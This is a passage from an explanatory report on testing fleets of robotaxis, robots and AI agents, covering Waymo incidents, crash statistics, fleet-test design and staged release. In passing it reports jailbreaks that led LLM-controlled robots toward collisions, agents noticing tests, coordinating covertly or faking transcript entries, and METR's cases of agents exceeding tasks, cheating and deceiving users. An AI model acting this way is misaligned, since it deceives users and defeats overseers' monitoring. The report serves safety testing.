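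Waymo's trouble with roadworks followed the same course. It paused freeway rides in May 2026, recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June, and resumed the rides in July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered the same closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. A day later, another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the state barred the company from freeways on 11 November, and that the latest incidents came after Waymo had made corrections. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

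Testers could have found this weakness with one car if they had tried enough layouts of cones, signs and lorries, but those tests could not have shown how many other cars would make the same mistake at the same closure.

### How many miles are enough?

Robotaxi companies usually support their safety claims with crashes per mile, because miles are a natural measure of exposure. Fatal crashes are so rare among human drivers that matching them takes an enormous distance. Kalra and Paddock, of the research organization RAND, worked out how far in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so the chance of a death in one mile, p, was 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. To show with 95% confidence that a robotaxi's rate is no higher, the fleet must drive n miles without a death, where

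(1 − p)^n = 0.05

This is the calculation behind the rule of three, and it gives

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3.00/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the roughly 275 million miles without a death required to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. If one death occurred, they would need about 435 million miles, assuming that deaths follow a Poisson distribution. Waymo said in December 2025 that it had driven more than 100 million miles autonomously. Even if none of those miles had involved a death, the upper bound on the death rate would have been about three per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate.

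Less severe crashes happen more often, so they provide evidence sooner. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports the newest figures, Waymo's claims of 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human-driven vehicles. Waymo also told the city of San Francisco that its rate of crashes there with serious or worse injuries was 88% below the human rate.

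How safe a robotaxi fleet appears depends heavily on which human drivers it is compared with. In a 2025 study of 56.7 million miles, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo used human crash rates from the cities where Waymo's cars operated and adjusted them for the streets the cars used. This is much fairer than using a national average that includes country roads. But the human group still includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, so beating it doesn't establish that a robotaxi is safer than a sober person in a new car. A comparison based on city streets is also weak evidence about safety on freeways.

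Raw crash counts are worse evidence than these rates because they don't account for miles driven. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo vehicles were in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes recorded in California by 19 November, but this may mostly reflect the size of Waymo's fleet. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year as it put more cars on the road, while an analysis of federal data showed its crashes per mile falling.

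The miles also accumulate over many versions of the software. Before Waymo's release of 20 August 2025, its cars had driven all their miles on earlier versions, so those miles could not reveal a flaw introduced in that release.

### Why miles say little about mass stoppages

Crash rates can leave out a mass stoppage entirely. A stationary car adds no miles and often no crashes, so the San Francisco power cut may hardly have changed Waymo's figures. Crash rates also leave out a 40-minute delay to an ambulance, even if the patient suffers for it, and driving into a closed construction zone without hitting anyone, which California called an "imminent hazard".

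Counting stoppages per mile would help only partly, because exposure to shared failures builds up much more slowly than mileage. Suppose 1,000 robotaxis in one city each drive 100 miles a day. In a year they cover 36.5 million miles, which is substantial evidence about ordinary crashes. But a citywide network failure would hit all of them together, so the year provides only 365 days of evidence about such failures. By the rule of three, a year without a mass stoppage is compatible with a true rate of up to about three a year. A fleet of 10,000 cars would cover ten times as many miles in that year but would still provide only 365 days of evidence about citywide failures. Operating in more cities would help if the cities didn't all depend on the same servers and updates.

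The more useful measurements are the largest number of cars stopped at the same time in a district, how long they block traffic, and how long an emergency dispatcher waits for an answer. At the San Francisco hearing, Waymo would not say how long its disabled vehicles had blocked traffic.

### Robots that run language models

Some robots use a language model to turn spoken requests into movements, so a jailbreak can have physical effects. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Robey and colleagues used a program that rewrote harmful requests until the model complied. The program succeeded against all three systems they tested: a simulated self-driving car, a wheeled robot, and a Unitree robot dog. The harmful requests included requests to collide with people and block an emergency exit.

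A robot can also do harm when its ordinary user asks it to. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Hundt et al., 2025) found that every model tested approved at least one seriously harmful command, such as having a robot take away someone's wheelchair or cane. The models were judging written commands, so the results don't show that a robot would actually injure someone. The models in both studies are also old, so the rates may not apply to current robots.

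Testing one robot is enough to find weaknesses like these, as with other flaws in a model. But the words alone don't determine whether an action is safe. Carrying a kettle across a kitchen is harmless until a child runs in front of the robot, and then the outcome depends on its sensors, its brakes and how quickly the model responds.

Robots can also infect one another. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the wireless setup of several Unitree robots that let a nearby attacker take control of one robot, which could then take over others within radio range on its own. An infected robot could be almost certain to infect any vulnerable robot that stays in range, so the reproduction number R would depend mainly on how many vulnerable robots are near each other. An infected robot in a warehouse with 29 others could infect them all,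 but it might infect none if the 30 robots were in houses far apart.

The researchers could find the flaw by examining a single robot, but a tester would need at least two to confirm that an infection spreads between robots. Using robots from different manufacturers would help limit the spread, because a robot without the flawed setup system can't be infected through it.

### Testing machines together

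Simulation is the cheapest way to run hundreds of machines at once, and the only safe way to rehearse many collisions. A simulated blackout with 800 cars could have revealed the San Francisco queue, but only if its designers had modeled the remote staff's limited capacity. A simulation in which the staff answered every request in ten seconds would have shown the cars crossing the city without trouble.

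Closed-course trials use real sensors and brakes, which a simulator may represent badly. With three or four cars, a tester can check whether they follow one another into a closed lane, or whether two block a narrow street. No test track has room for 829 cars and a city's traffic. These trials are therefore best for measuring how machines behave at close quarters, and a simulation can then use those measurements to model a larger fleet.

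Companies also expand in stages. Paoletto (2026) writes in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo enters new areas through closed-course trials and then phased testing on public roads. A staged release has to last long enough for rare situations to come up. The school-bus investigation began with an incident in Atlanta on 22 September, about a month after the faulty release, so a trial of a few days could easily have missed the flaw.

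Expanding a fleet in stages can also give false reassurance about shared resources. In the earlier example, where staff answer ten requests a minute, a company could grow from 50 cars to 400 and still see hardly any delay in a blackout. At 800 cars, the delay would be half an hour. Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, want operators to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size, according to a Reuters analysis carried by LexisNexis (2025).

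A drill tests the people and equipment that the cars depend on. The operator could send its remote staff requests from 800 simulated cars while city dispatchers call the hotline. One San Francisco supervisor said that state law requires a response within 30 seconds in some emergencies, and that limit would be a clear pass mark. The operator could also disconnect a few real cars on a closed road and see where they stop.

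The drill should remove power and communications together, because a disaster could cut both at once. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the San Francisco blackout also affected mobile networks. The blackout cut power at some of Waymo's own facilities too, so the company had started recalling cars to its depot two hours before requests surged. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman says regulators should demand proof that operators can handle an earthquake. A drill can't fully prove that, but it would reveal failures such as an unanswered hotline.

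### Lessons for software agents

The queue for human help is probably the most useful lesson for fleets that don't control vehicles or robots. If each of the telephone company's agents must ask a supervisor before paying more than £40, the supervisors may keep up on a normal day but fall hours behind when a broken cable prompts thousands of complaints. Testing one agent would confirm that it asks for approval, but the company would also need to know how many agents are likely to ask at once and what each does while it waits.

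Evidence about shared failures also accumulates slowly for software agents. A million conversations in one day without an outage provide only one day's evidence about the risk of an outage that would affect every agent.

Mileage figures are harder to apply to software agents. Drivers have decades of crash records per mile, but customer-service clerks have no comparable record of harm per conversation, and agents' tasks vary much more than miles do. Stopping is also usually safer for a software agent than for a car, which can block an ambulance. An idle agent may only keep a customer waiting, unless it controls something that others urgently need. Some software failures, such as leaking a password, are still as permanent as a collision.

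Software fleets can also grow much faster than fleets of cars. A robotaxi company has to buy, equip and insure each car, so it has months to hire and train remote staff. The telephone company could double its agents in an afternoon without adding any supervisors.

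## How is a test of a whole fleet designed?

A fleet test runs a group of agents together in a controlled environment and measures the harm the group does as a whole. Suppose a chain of 100 hardware shops plans to give each shop a purchasing agent. All the agents will run on the same model and order from a shared list of suppliers, where they can also leave notes for each other. The chain wants to know what would happen if a false notice about a supplier appeared on the list. To design the test, its testers have to make nine decisions.

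| Step | Choice in the purchasing test |
|---|---|
| Name the harm | Money lost and empty shelves across the whole chain |
| List what the agents share | The model, the instructions, the supplier list and the suppliers' stock |
| Choose the numbers and models | 1, 10 or 100 agents, on one model or a mixture of two |
| Set who can contact whom | Agents can write notes on the list, or can only read it |
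| Give tasks and incentives | Keep one shop stocked as cheaply as possible |
| Inject a fault | A false notice on day 3 that the cheapest supplier will stop delivering |
| Choose the duration | Ten simulated working days |
| Measure | Losses, shops out of stock at the same time, hours to detection and recovery |
| Stop | On day 10, or at once if an agent reaches anything outside the test |

### Naming the harm

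The test has to look for harm that the agents cause as a group. An agent that changes supplier after a warning has done nothing wrong, and a grader who read only its orders would pass it. The testers find the chain's loss by adding up the orders of all 100 agents.

Testers who don't know which harms to look for can start with the six failure modes in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide by the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. It covers agents that one organisation controls. These agents can pass on each other's errors, lose information in messages, share a blind spot if they are copies of one model, go along with a group that is wrong, misjudge what other agents know, or each pursue a sensible goal with a bad joint result. The false notice could trigger most of these failures. The guide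 offers methods and examples but no measured failure rates, and it leaves out severity because that depends on the deployment.

A good way to make a harm testable is to write it as a rule that several agents must jointly follow. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, built five simulated office workflows around such rules and ran them with ten models.

| Rule for the group | Failure | Runs with the failure |
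|---|---|---|
| Compensation to one customer stays under a shared cap | Separate payments add up to more than the cap | 47 of 60 (78%) |
| Restricted information reaches only authorized staff | An agent passes it to an unauthorized requester | 70 of 90 (78%) |
| A contract goes to the reviewer who has the relevant policy | Another reviewer gets it | 149 of 240 (62%) |
| The customer learns the true status of a discount | The final email misstates its approval or submission | 38 of 150 (25%) |
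| An incident report names the true cause | The reviewer accepts a vice-president's false claim against a vendor | 24 of 120 (20%) |

In the compensation workflow, five agents with roles such as support and billing dealt with the same customer in turn. Each could pay up to its own limit without approval, so the total could pass the cap without any single payment breaking a rule. When the researchers increased the pressure to perform, agents paid out more and checked the customer's earlier payments less often. In the incident workflow, reviewers wrongly blamed the vendor in 20% of runs when the claim came from a vice-president with power over them, and in 2% when it came from an intern.

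Ma and colleagues designed the workflows to make these failures possible, so the rates aren't estimates of how often real companies would see them. The compensation figure also comes from only six runs per model, but it was taken directly from the payment ledger, which is much firmer evidence than an AI grader's opinion. No model was the safest in all five workflows, so a company can't choose the safest model from its score in just one of them.

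They also tried to repair the workflows. One AI agent diagnosed each failure from the record of a run, another changed the workflow, and a third reviewed the change. They then ran each repaired workflow 20 times with one model, and the original failure came back in three of the 100 runs, all involving the discount. This is promising, but by the rule of three, a workflow with no failures in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 15%. New audits of the repaired workflows also produced 30 findings about other problems, so a tester should repeat the whole test after a repair, not only the part that failed.

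### Building the fleet

The tester should run the agents exactly as the company will deploy them. Reid and colleagues warn that a small change to an agent's instructions or tools in effect creates a different agent. They also suggest rewording the instructions without changing their meaning to see whether the group's behaviour depends on the wording.

A tester can change the things the agents share one at a time to find out which ones matter, as Pierucci and colleagues propose. In an experiment they describe, agents browsed a feed of 48 news items and endorsed some of them. The researchers shuffled the feed for every visit and varied whether agents could see earlier endorsements. The agents chose almost entirely from the first few positions, and earlier endorsements affected their choices only among those items. If the feed had always been in the same order, the agents would have endorsed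 mostly the same few items, and the researchers might have concluded that the agents were copying each other.

Purchasing agents could easily have a similar bias. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market where some agents bought for customers and others sold for businesses. The buyers strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a better offer. The chain's testers should therefore shuffle the supplier list between runs and vary which supplier answers first. Otherwise the agents might rush to one supplier because it was listed first or replied first, rather than because of the false notice.

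The buyers in that market also did much worse as it grew. Size is hard to test because other things tend to change with it. If the testers gave the simulated suppliers ten times as much stock whenever they ran ten times as many agents, the agents would never compete for the last pallet of cement. Real suppliers won't carry more stock just because the chain has installed more agents, so the simulated suppliers' stock should stay the same at every fleet size.

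### Injecting faults

Testers cause faults deliberately because waiting for them to happen would take too long. *MA-Mesh* (2026) borrows a practice called chaos engineering from Netflix, which shut down parts of its service on purpose to see whether the rest would keep working. The paper's tests shut down agents mid-task, alter their prompts, or disturb their inputs and outputs. Another test applies all three kinds of fault at random, so several can occur at once.

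Faults in the messages between agents can be hard to notice. In *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a program intercepted messages between agents and lost, delayed, duplicated or altered them. The researchers ran more than 29,000 trials, including clean ones where messages passed through the same program unchanged. About 80% of the trials with a fault failed. Among the failures with complete records, 21% gave no immediate sign of a problem, and this rose to 76% when only part of a message had arrived. An incomplete message can look complete, so a tester who counts only error messages would miss most failures of this kind.

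Groups with a flat structure completed 53% of their tasks despite the faults, compared with about 3% for groups that worked in a sequence or a hierarchy. Most of the flat groups' advantage came from cases where an agent could get the missing evidence by another route. Switching to a flat structure rescued 19–27% of the failed cases that the researchers compared, but switching to another model rescued less than 5%. This is good evidence that a fleet test should pay as much attention to who can contact whom as to the choice of model, at least for faults of this kind.

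Testers also have to check that the fault reaches the agents. Zhou and colleagues analysed only the 15,882 trials where it did, because some trials ended before the affected message was due. If half of the purchasing agents never open the supplier list after day 3, testers can't tell from their normal orders whether they would believe the notice.

A harder question is whether to inject faults separately or together. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested 16 models on 618 tasks in simulated apps for things such as email and payments. They prepared each task in a clean version, a version with each hazard alone, and a version with every hazard that suited the task. There were four hazards:

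- A person with no authority over the task asks the agent to change it.
- A record contains planted instructions.
- A message asks for a change in an app that the task doesn't involve.
- An action returns an error that doesn't reveal whether it went through.

The average success rate fell from 69.5% in the clean version to 31.3% with the four hazards combined. The drops from each hazard tested separately add up to 67.3 percentage points, but the combined drop was only 38.2 points because the hazards often spoiled the same tasks. Adding up the results of separate tests would therefore have overstated the damage.

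But separate tests also missed some failures. Of the failures flagged in the combined runs, 18.9% occurred in none of the matching runs with a single hazard. Lia and Dipta call this an upper bound, because they couldn't always observe the underlying outcome directly. Chance probably accounts for some of these failures too, since an agent that makes a mistake half the time may avoid it in one run and make it in the next. Lia and Dipta tested one agent at a time and left out requests from other AI agents, so the figure may be quite different for a fleet.

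The sensible order is to inject each fault alone first and then try the combinations that seem most dangerous. For the purchasing agents, one such combination is the false notice on a day when the cheapest supplier's website is down. Either fault alone might do little harm, but with the website down, the agents couldn't check whether the notice is true.

### What to measure

The basic measure is the total harm the fleet does in one complete trial, called a fleet run. For the shops, this is the extra money they spend because of the false notice. Dividing the total by the number of agents gives the harm per agent, and comparing that figure across fleet sizes shows how harm changes as the fleet grows. If the agents don't affect each other, the harm per agent should stay about the same.

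The effect of interaction is the total harm minus the harm from the same number of isolated agents. If H is the average total for a fleet of N agents and h is the average for one agent working alone, the difference is

H − N × h

A positive result means the group does more harm than its members would separately. The result can be negative, for instance if one agent discovers that the notice is false and warns the rest.

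The largest simultaneous failure is the highest number of agents, or of the people and places they serve, in trouble at the same moment. If fifty shops run out of cement on different days, they can borrow from each other, but they probably can't if they all run out on the same afternoon. Testers usually report the worst run, which tends to be worse the more runs they do, so they should compare fleets only over equal numbers of runs.

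Time to detection is the time from the arrival of the fault until someone reports it, and time to recovery is the time from that report until the agents are working normally again. A larger fleet can have a shorter time to detection but a longer time to recovery. If the fault is a false notice, for example, more agents might spot it, but more will also have already acted on it.

Some simpler measures would miss the harm. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a cumulative unsafe-action rate, based on how often any agent's action breaks a safety rule. In the compensation workflow, that rate could be zero even when the total passed the cap. The framework also defines a cumulative risk from actions that are harmless on their own, but leaves measuring it to a later revision.

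### Why a thousand agents can be one data point

Suppose the chain runs 100 agents once and 58 shops run out of stock together. That run is one observation of a fleet, even though 100 agents took part. In another run, one agent might check with the supplier within an hour and post a correction, and hardly any shops would run out.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives a similar example from computer networks. A million packets of data from one simulated run are a single experimental unit observed a million times. Counting the packets as separate units, a mistake statisticians call pseudoreplication, makes results look far more certain than they are. Researchers can avoid this by reducing each run to one number, such as its total loss, and comparing those numbers across runs.

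The size of the mistake depends on how strongly the agents in a run are correlated. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026), groups of eight copies of one model discussed a budget for 30 rounds and answered a short personality questionnaire before and after. At the highest correlation within runs, about 0.13, eight agents provided about as much information as four independent ones. By the earlier formula for the effective number of instances, 1,000 agents with that correlation would provide about as much as eight independent ones.

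Zheng and colleagues estimated a correlation near or slightly below zero in other conditions, so counting agents separately would sometimes do little harm. But a tester can't know this beforehand, and treating each run as one observation is safe either way.

Their paper also explains why three runs per condition are too few. A permutation test calculates how often randomly reshuffling the results between two conditions would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. Six results can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways. Even if all three runs in one condition are worse than all three in the other, that division and its mirror image make up 2 of the 20, so the p-value can never be below 0.10. Researchers usually want one below 0.05. Four runs per condition allow 70 divisions and a minimum p-value of 2/70, or about 0.03.

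Testing for rare disasters takes many more runs. Showing that a fleet has less than a 1% chance of collapse requires about 300 runs with no collapse, or 30,000 agents if each fleet has 100.

More runs help only if they vary in the ways that matter. Twenty runs with the same false notice measure only how agents respond to that notice, and a notice worded differently might fool very few agents. The chain should write 20 different notices, one for each run, and use the same set in every condition.

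### Choosing the comparisons

A fleet of 100 agents will usually lose more money than one agent simply because it places more orders. The testers therefore also run 100 isolated agents, each with its own copy of the supplier list and its own simulated suppliers. If these agents lose as much in total as the fleet, testing one agent and multiplying its loss by 100 would have been enough.

The isolated agents need as much computing as the fleet. Agents that read and write notes process more text, and this alone can change what they do. Zheng and colleagues found this when they added a control group. In their main experiment, agents that had discussed the budget changed their questionnaire answers more than agents that had only read their instructions. The control agents had no partners and wrote to themselves for as many turns as the others talked. They showed about three-quarters of the extra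 change, and the remaining gap was small enough to be chance. Without this control, the researchers would have attributed all of the extra change to conversation. Their title still emphasizes social interaction more than the comparison supports.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and group structure with equal computing. Compared with a single agent, groups did up to 81% better on financial analysis and up to 70% worse on a planning game. Mistakes spread more when agents worked separately and nobody checked their results than when a central agent checked them. The study measured how well agents completed tasks, so it is only indirect evidence about safety. Still, it is a strong reason not to assume that a group will be better or worse than one agent.

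Another comparison keeps the agents in the same environment but turns off their messages. The purchasing agents would still compete for the same stock, but they could no longer read each other's notes. If the losses stay high, banning notes would be a poor remedy. But turning off the official messaging tool may not be enough, since OpenAI's agents communicated through a service for software packages. The testers should check the records for improvised messages, for example in the comments field of an order.

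The last comparison uses a fleet that mixes two models, to test whether the harm depends on the agents being copies of one model. It also requires a fleet made up only of the second model, because otherwise the testers couldn't tell whether the mixture had helped or the second model was harder to fool.

### Worked example: the purchasing test

Suppose the chain does 20 runs of each kind of fleet. The cheapest supplier can serve every shop, but the next cheapest can take only 20 extra orders a day, after which shops must pay much more or wait. In each run, the false notice appears on day 3. Every run has a matching clean run, in which the notice only gives the supplier's new telephone number. The loss is the extra spending over that clean run. The figures for one agent come from the isolated agents, taken one at a time.

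**All the results in this table are invented.**

| Fleet | Average loss per run | Loss per agent | Most shops out of stock at once, in the worst run | Hours to first report | Hours from report to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 agent | £40 | £40 | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| 10 agents, notes on | £420 | £42 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| 100 isolated agents | £4,000 | £40 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 agents, notes off | £9,000 | £90 | 31 | 1 | 8 |
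| 100 agents, notes on | £15,000 | £150 | 58 | 3 | 30 |
| 100 agents on a second model, notes on | £13,000 | £130 | 49 | 3 | 26 |
| 50 agents on each model, notes on | £11,000 | £110 | 37 | 2 | 19 |

The full fleet of 100 agents loses £15,000, but multiplying the ten-agent test's loss by ten would give an estimate of only £4,200. The estimate is too low because the second supplier's spare stock never runs out in the smaller test.

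Isolated agents lose £4,000 and agents that share suppliers lose £9,000, so competition for stock accounts for £5,000 of the extra £11,000. The notes account for the other £6,000, presumably because agents repeat the false warning to each other. Banning notes would prevent only that £6,000, and the chain might do better to limit how many shops can change supplier on the same day.

The fleet with notes is slower to report the false notice than 100 agents working in isolation, taking three hours instead of one, perhaps because agents that see others repeat the warning don't check it. One agent takes 20 hours, but comparing the fleet with one agent doesn't isolate the effect of the notes, because 100 agents also have 100 chances to notice.

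The testers also need to know how much the results would vary if they repeated the test. Suppose the total loss has a standard deviation of £6,000 between runs of the fleet with notes. The standard error of the average is then £6,000/√20, or about £1,340, and the 95% confidence interval is about £12,200 to £17,800. If the testers wrongly treated all 2,000 agents as independent, with a standard deviation of £200 each, they would get an interval of about £14,100 to £15,900, which is less than a third as wide.

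The two single-model fleets lose £14,000 on average, £3,000 more than the mixed fleet. With the same variation between runs in all three fleets, the margin of error on that difference is about £3,300, so mixing models may have no effect on losses. Halving the margin would take four times as many runs.

One run of each kind of fleet needs 510 agents, so 20 runs and their clean matches need 20,400. If each agent used £5 of computing, the test would cost about £102,000, and four times as many runs would cost over £400,000. A cheaper plan would be to run every fleet a few times, then spend most of the money on the comparison that would change the chain's decision.

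### Would a real fleet behave the same way?

A fleet test usually needs simulated people, and they may not behave like real ones. In EAIR, GPT-5.6 Sol played people such as the customer who asks for compensation, so all 60 compensation runs depended on how that one model portrayed a complaining customer. In the purchasing test, agents could disprove the notice almost at once if the simulated supplier answered every question within a minute, but a real supplier might be closed until Monday.

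Comparing the simulation with real records can reveal such errors. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) compared 30 separate 30-day runs of a simulated technology forum with 30 periods of the same length from Voat, a real forum, using the same measures of activity and toxicity for both. The chain could check its simulated suppliers' prices, stock and reply times against past orders. It couldn't check the agents this way, because its past buyers were people.

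Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor, with a larger factor for a less trustworthy simulation. This is better than using the rate unadjusted, but choosing the factor is largely a matter of judgement. The method also gives an estimate of zero whenever the test finds no failures, however large the factor. Applying the factor to the upper bound on the rate would avoid that problem.

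Results may not extend to larger fleets either. In the invented example, the losses jump somewhere between 10 and 100 agents, and runs with 20 and 50 would help locate the jump. The table can't be used to predict the losses with 1,000 agents. A third supplier might run out, or the loss per agent might level off because nearly every shop was already affected. The testers could simulate the larger fleet with simple programs that copy the agents' measured habits, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face invented a new way to cooperate, which such programs would never do.

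As with the simulated vending machines, agents may also recognize the test and behave differently than they would at work. In a fleet, one agent can tell the others. Suppose each agent has a 2% chance of realizing that the suppliers aren't real. A test of one agent would rarely be affected, but among 100 agents the chance that at least one realizes is 87%, and that agent could write its suspicion on the shared list. If the others then behaved better, the testers might conclude that large fleets are safer than small ones.

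Searching the agents' messages and reasoning for such suspicions is worthwhile, but it will miss an agent that suspects a test and doesn't write it down. The testers could also tell the agents in a randomly chosen half of the runs that the suppliers are simulated. If losses hardly differ between the two halves, recognizing the test probably has little effect on this harm. If they differ a lot, the testers shouldn't rely on the results until they have made the simulation more convincing.

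### Containing the test

A fleet test can do real damage, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Contact between runs that the testers meant to keep apart also makes the statistics unreliable. If an agent in one purchasing run leaves a message that agents in the other 19 can read, the chain may have to count all 20 sets of results as one observation.

The testers should therefore verify the isolation. Before any agent starts, they can try to reach the internet, the other runs and the company's own systems from an agent's machine. They should list every service that more than one run uses, including routine ones such as software downloads. They can also put a different random string in each run and search for it in the other runs' records. They should use dummy payment accounts and passwords, so that an agent that escapes has nothing valuable to use. They should store the records of network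 traffic where agents can't alter them, since some of OpenAI's agents put false entries in their own transcripts.

The test also needs a reliable way to stop it. OpenAI's on-call staff let a run continue despite a security alert, so it is unwise to leave the decision entirely to whoever is on duty. The testers should write down in advance what ends a run, such as any connection to an address outside the test, and have a program outside the agents' reach end it automatically. Any background programs or scheduled jobs that the agents have started, like those in *Agents of Chaos*, also have to be stopped.

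A rehearsal with a harmless task would show how long it takes to stop the fleet. If each of 100 agents acts once every five seconds and stopping them takes two minutes, the fleet will carry out 2,400 actions after the order to stop. The testers should check again an hour later that nothing has restarted.

The results should include runs that end early, along with the reason each one stopped and the harm it had caused by then. Some of the worst runs will probably be among them, so leaving them out would make the fleet look safer than it is.

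## What can be measured only in live deployment?

Before release, the telephone company can test its agents with invented customers, but it can't reproduce what real customers will do. Someone who gets £40 for mentioning a late bill might post the trick online, and thousands of people could try it the next day. A test could show that the agents fall for the trick, but not how fast it would spread.

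Some customers will send their own AI assistants to ask for the refund. Other companies run those assistants and can change their models or instructions overnight, so the telephone company can't put an accurate copy in its test. It also can't run a full-scale test of a hazard that depends on a system it doesn't control, such as a bank's payment system that other firms' agents are using at the same time.

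### Releasing in stages

A company can measure these hazards while limiting how many people they affect by releasing the new agents in stages. It gives them a small share of the work, compares their results with those of the old service, and enlarges the share only if nothing has gone badly wrong.

The company should fix its stopping rule before the first stage, because managers who have already announced a release will be tempted to explain away a bad day. Suppose the first stage covers 500 conversations a day, in which the old service would have made about ten wrong refunds. If errors are independent and follow a Poisson distribution, an equally good new service will make 15 or more on about 8% of days. A rule that stops the release at 15 in a day would therefore have about a 93% chance of stopping a harmless release within 30 days. Raising the threshold to 20 cuts that chance to about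 10%. If the new agents make twice as many errors as the old service, the higher threshold still has about a 90% chance of stopping the release within three days. Serious harms need a separate rule, which might stop the release after a single case.

The control group consists of the customers who still get the old service. The company has to measure both groups over the same period, since a storm that breaks cables will increase complaints under either service. It should also choose at random which customers get the new agents, because otherwise the agents might get the easiest customers.

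Random assignment can still fail if the two groups share an environment. In the earlier example, agents held two engineer appointments for each customer. If the new agents did this in a calendar shared by both groups, everyone would wait longer, and the comparison would show no difference between the groups. The company could avoid this by assigning whole towns, each with its own engineers and calendar. But each town would then count as roughly one observation, like a fleet run, however many customers lived there.

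### Why a 1% stage can miss the hazard

Ten agents can form 45 pairs, while 1,000 can form 499,500, so a first deployment stage with 1% of the agents has only about one ten-thousandth of the pairs. If each pair had a one-in-100,000 chance of a harmful clash on any day, the full fleet would average about five clashes a day, while the ten agents in the first stage would average one in about six years.

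Hazards that spread can stay hidden even longer. In the earlier example of false fraud warnings, each affected agent had 30 readers, and the reproduction number R was 1.2. During a staged release, some of those readers would be human clerks, and if they never pick up the habit, R depends on how many readers are new agents.

| Share of readers that are new agents | New agents that read each one's notes | R | Result of one agent starting the habit |
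|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 | 0.012 | 1.01 affected agents on average |
| 10% | 3 | 0.12 | 1.14 on average |
| 50% | 15 | 0.6 | 2.5 on average |
| 100% | 30 | 1.2 | 31% chance of an outbreak reaching about 310 |

Even halfway through the release, the company would see only small outbreaks and might think the hazard was minor. But if it had recorded which agents picked up the habit from which others, it could have estimated R at 0.6 and predicted that doubling the share would push R above 1.

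A company with a much larger fleet could also group the first agents it deploys. With 100,000 agents, a 1% stage has 1,000. If they all serve one region and read mostly each other's notes, R will be close to 1.2 from the start. Ten agents can't reproduce this, because each has at most nine others to influence. But grouping the agents concentrates the risk on that region's customers.

### What to record

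An incident count means little without a record of how much the agents were used. The company needs to keep at least the following.

| Record | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Number of instances | How many run at once, hour by hour, including the peak |
| Agent-hours | The total time that all instances spend working |
| Shared services | Which files, accounts and tools each instance reads or changes |
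| Incidents | Events that did harm, under a definition fixed in advance |
| Near misses | Events that would have done harm if a safeguard or luck had not prevented it |
| Times | When each event began, and when someone noticed |

A thousand agents that work around the clock for 30 days accumulate 720,000 agent-hours. If they cause 36 incidents, the rate is 5 per 100,000 agent-hours. A separate rate for near misses is useful because they are usually more common, so a change shows up sooner. For example, the number of bad refunds that a supervisor blocks might double weeks before one gets through.

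The same 36 incidents could be scattered over the month or mostly fall on one day. To check for clusters in time, the company can divide the variance of the daily counts by their average. If incidents are independent and the rate is steady, this ratio should be close to 1. If 20 of the 36 happen on one day and the others on 16 separate days, the ratio is about 10. The company can then look up which services those 20 agents had in common.

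Anderson points out that reviewing each agent's record separately can miss harm divided among several agents. The records also have to be safe from the agents. In an October 2026 post summarized in METR's *Updates*, METR's researchers urged companies to protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure.

### METR's 44 incidents

The best-known collection of agent incidents, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, does not show how often they occur. METR published it in May 2026 as part of its Frontier Risk Report, a study of the most capable models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The collection includes 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of these, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

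Of the 44 cases, METR found 18 in its own tests of the models' abilities, 24 in public documents, and two in anonymous reports from the companies. It left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and it believes most of the public cases happened in real use.

METR had found more than 100 solutions in its own tests that it judged to be cheating, and it picked the 18 most interesting after a quick review. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Counting cases by company would make Anthropic look seven times as bad as OpenAI, when Anthropic may just have published more. Nobody recorded how much AI activity the cases were drawn from, either.

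The collection is still good evidence that these behaviours occur and of the forms they take. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish the task, or to appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain lasting power. It judged that agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

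METR also reports that none of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. But an agent that did erase the evidence would be unlikely to appear in the collection, and METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

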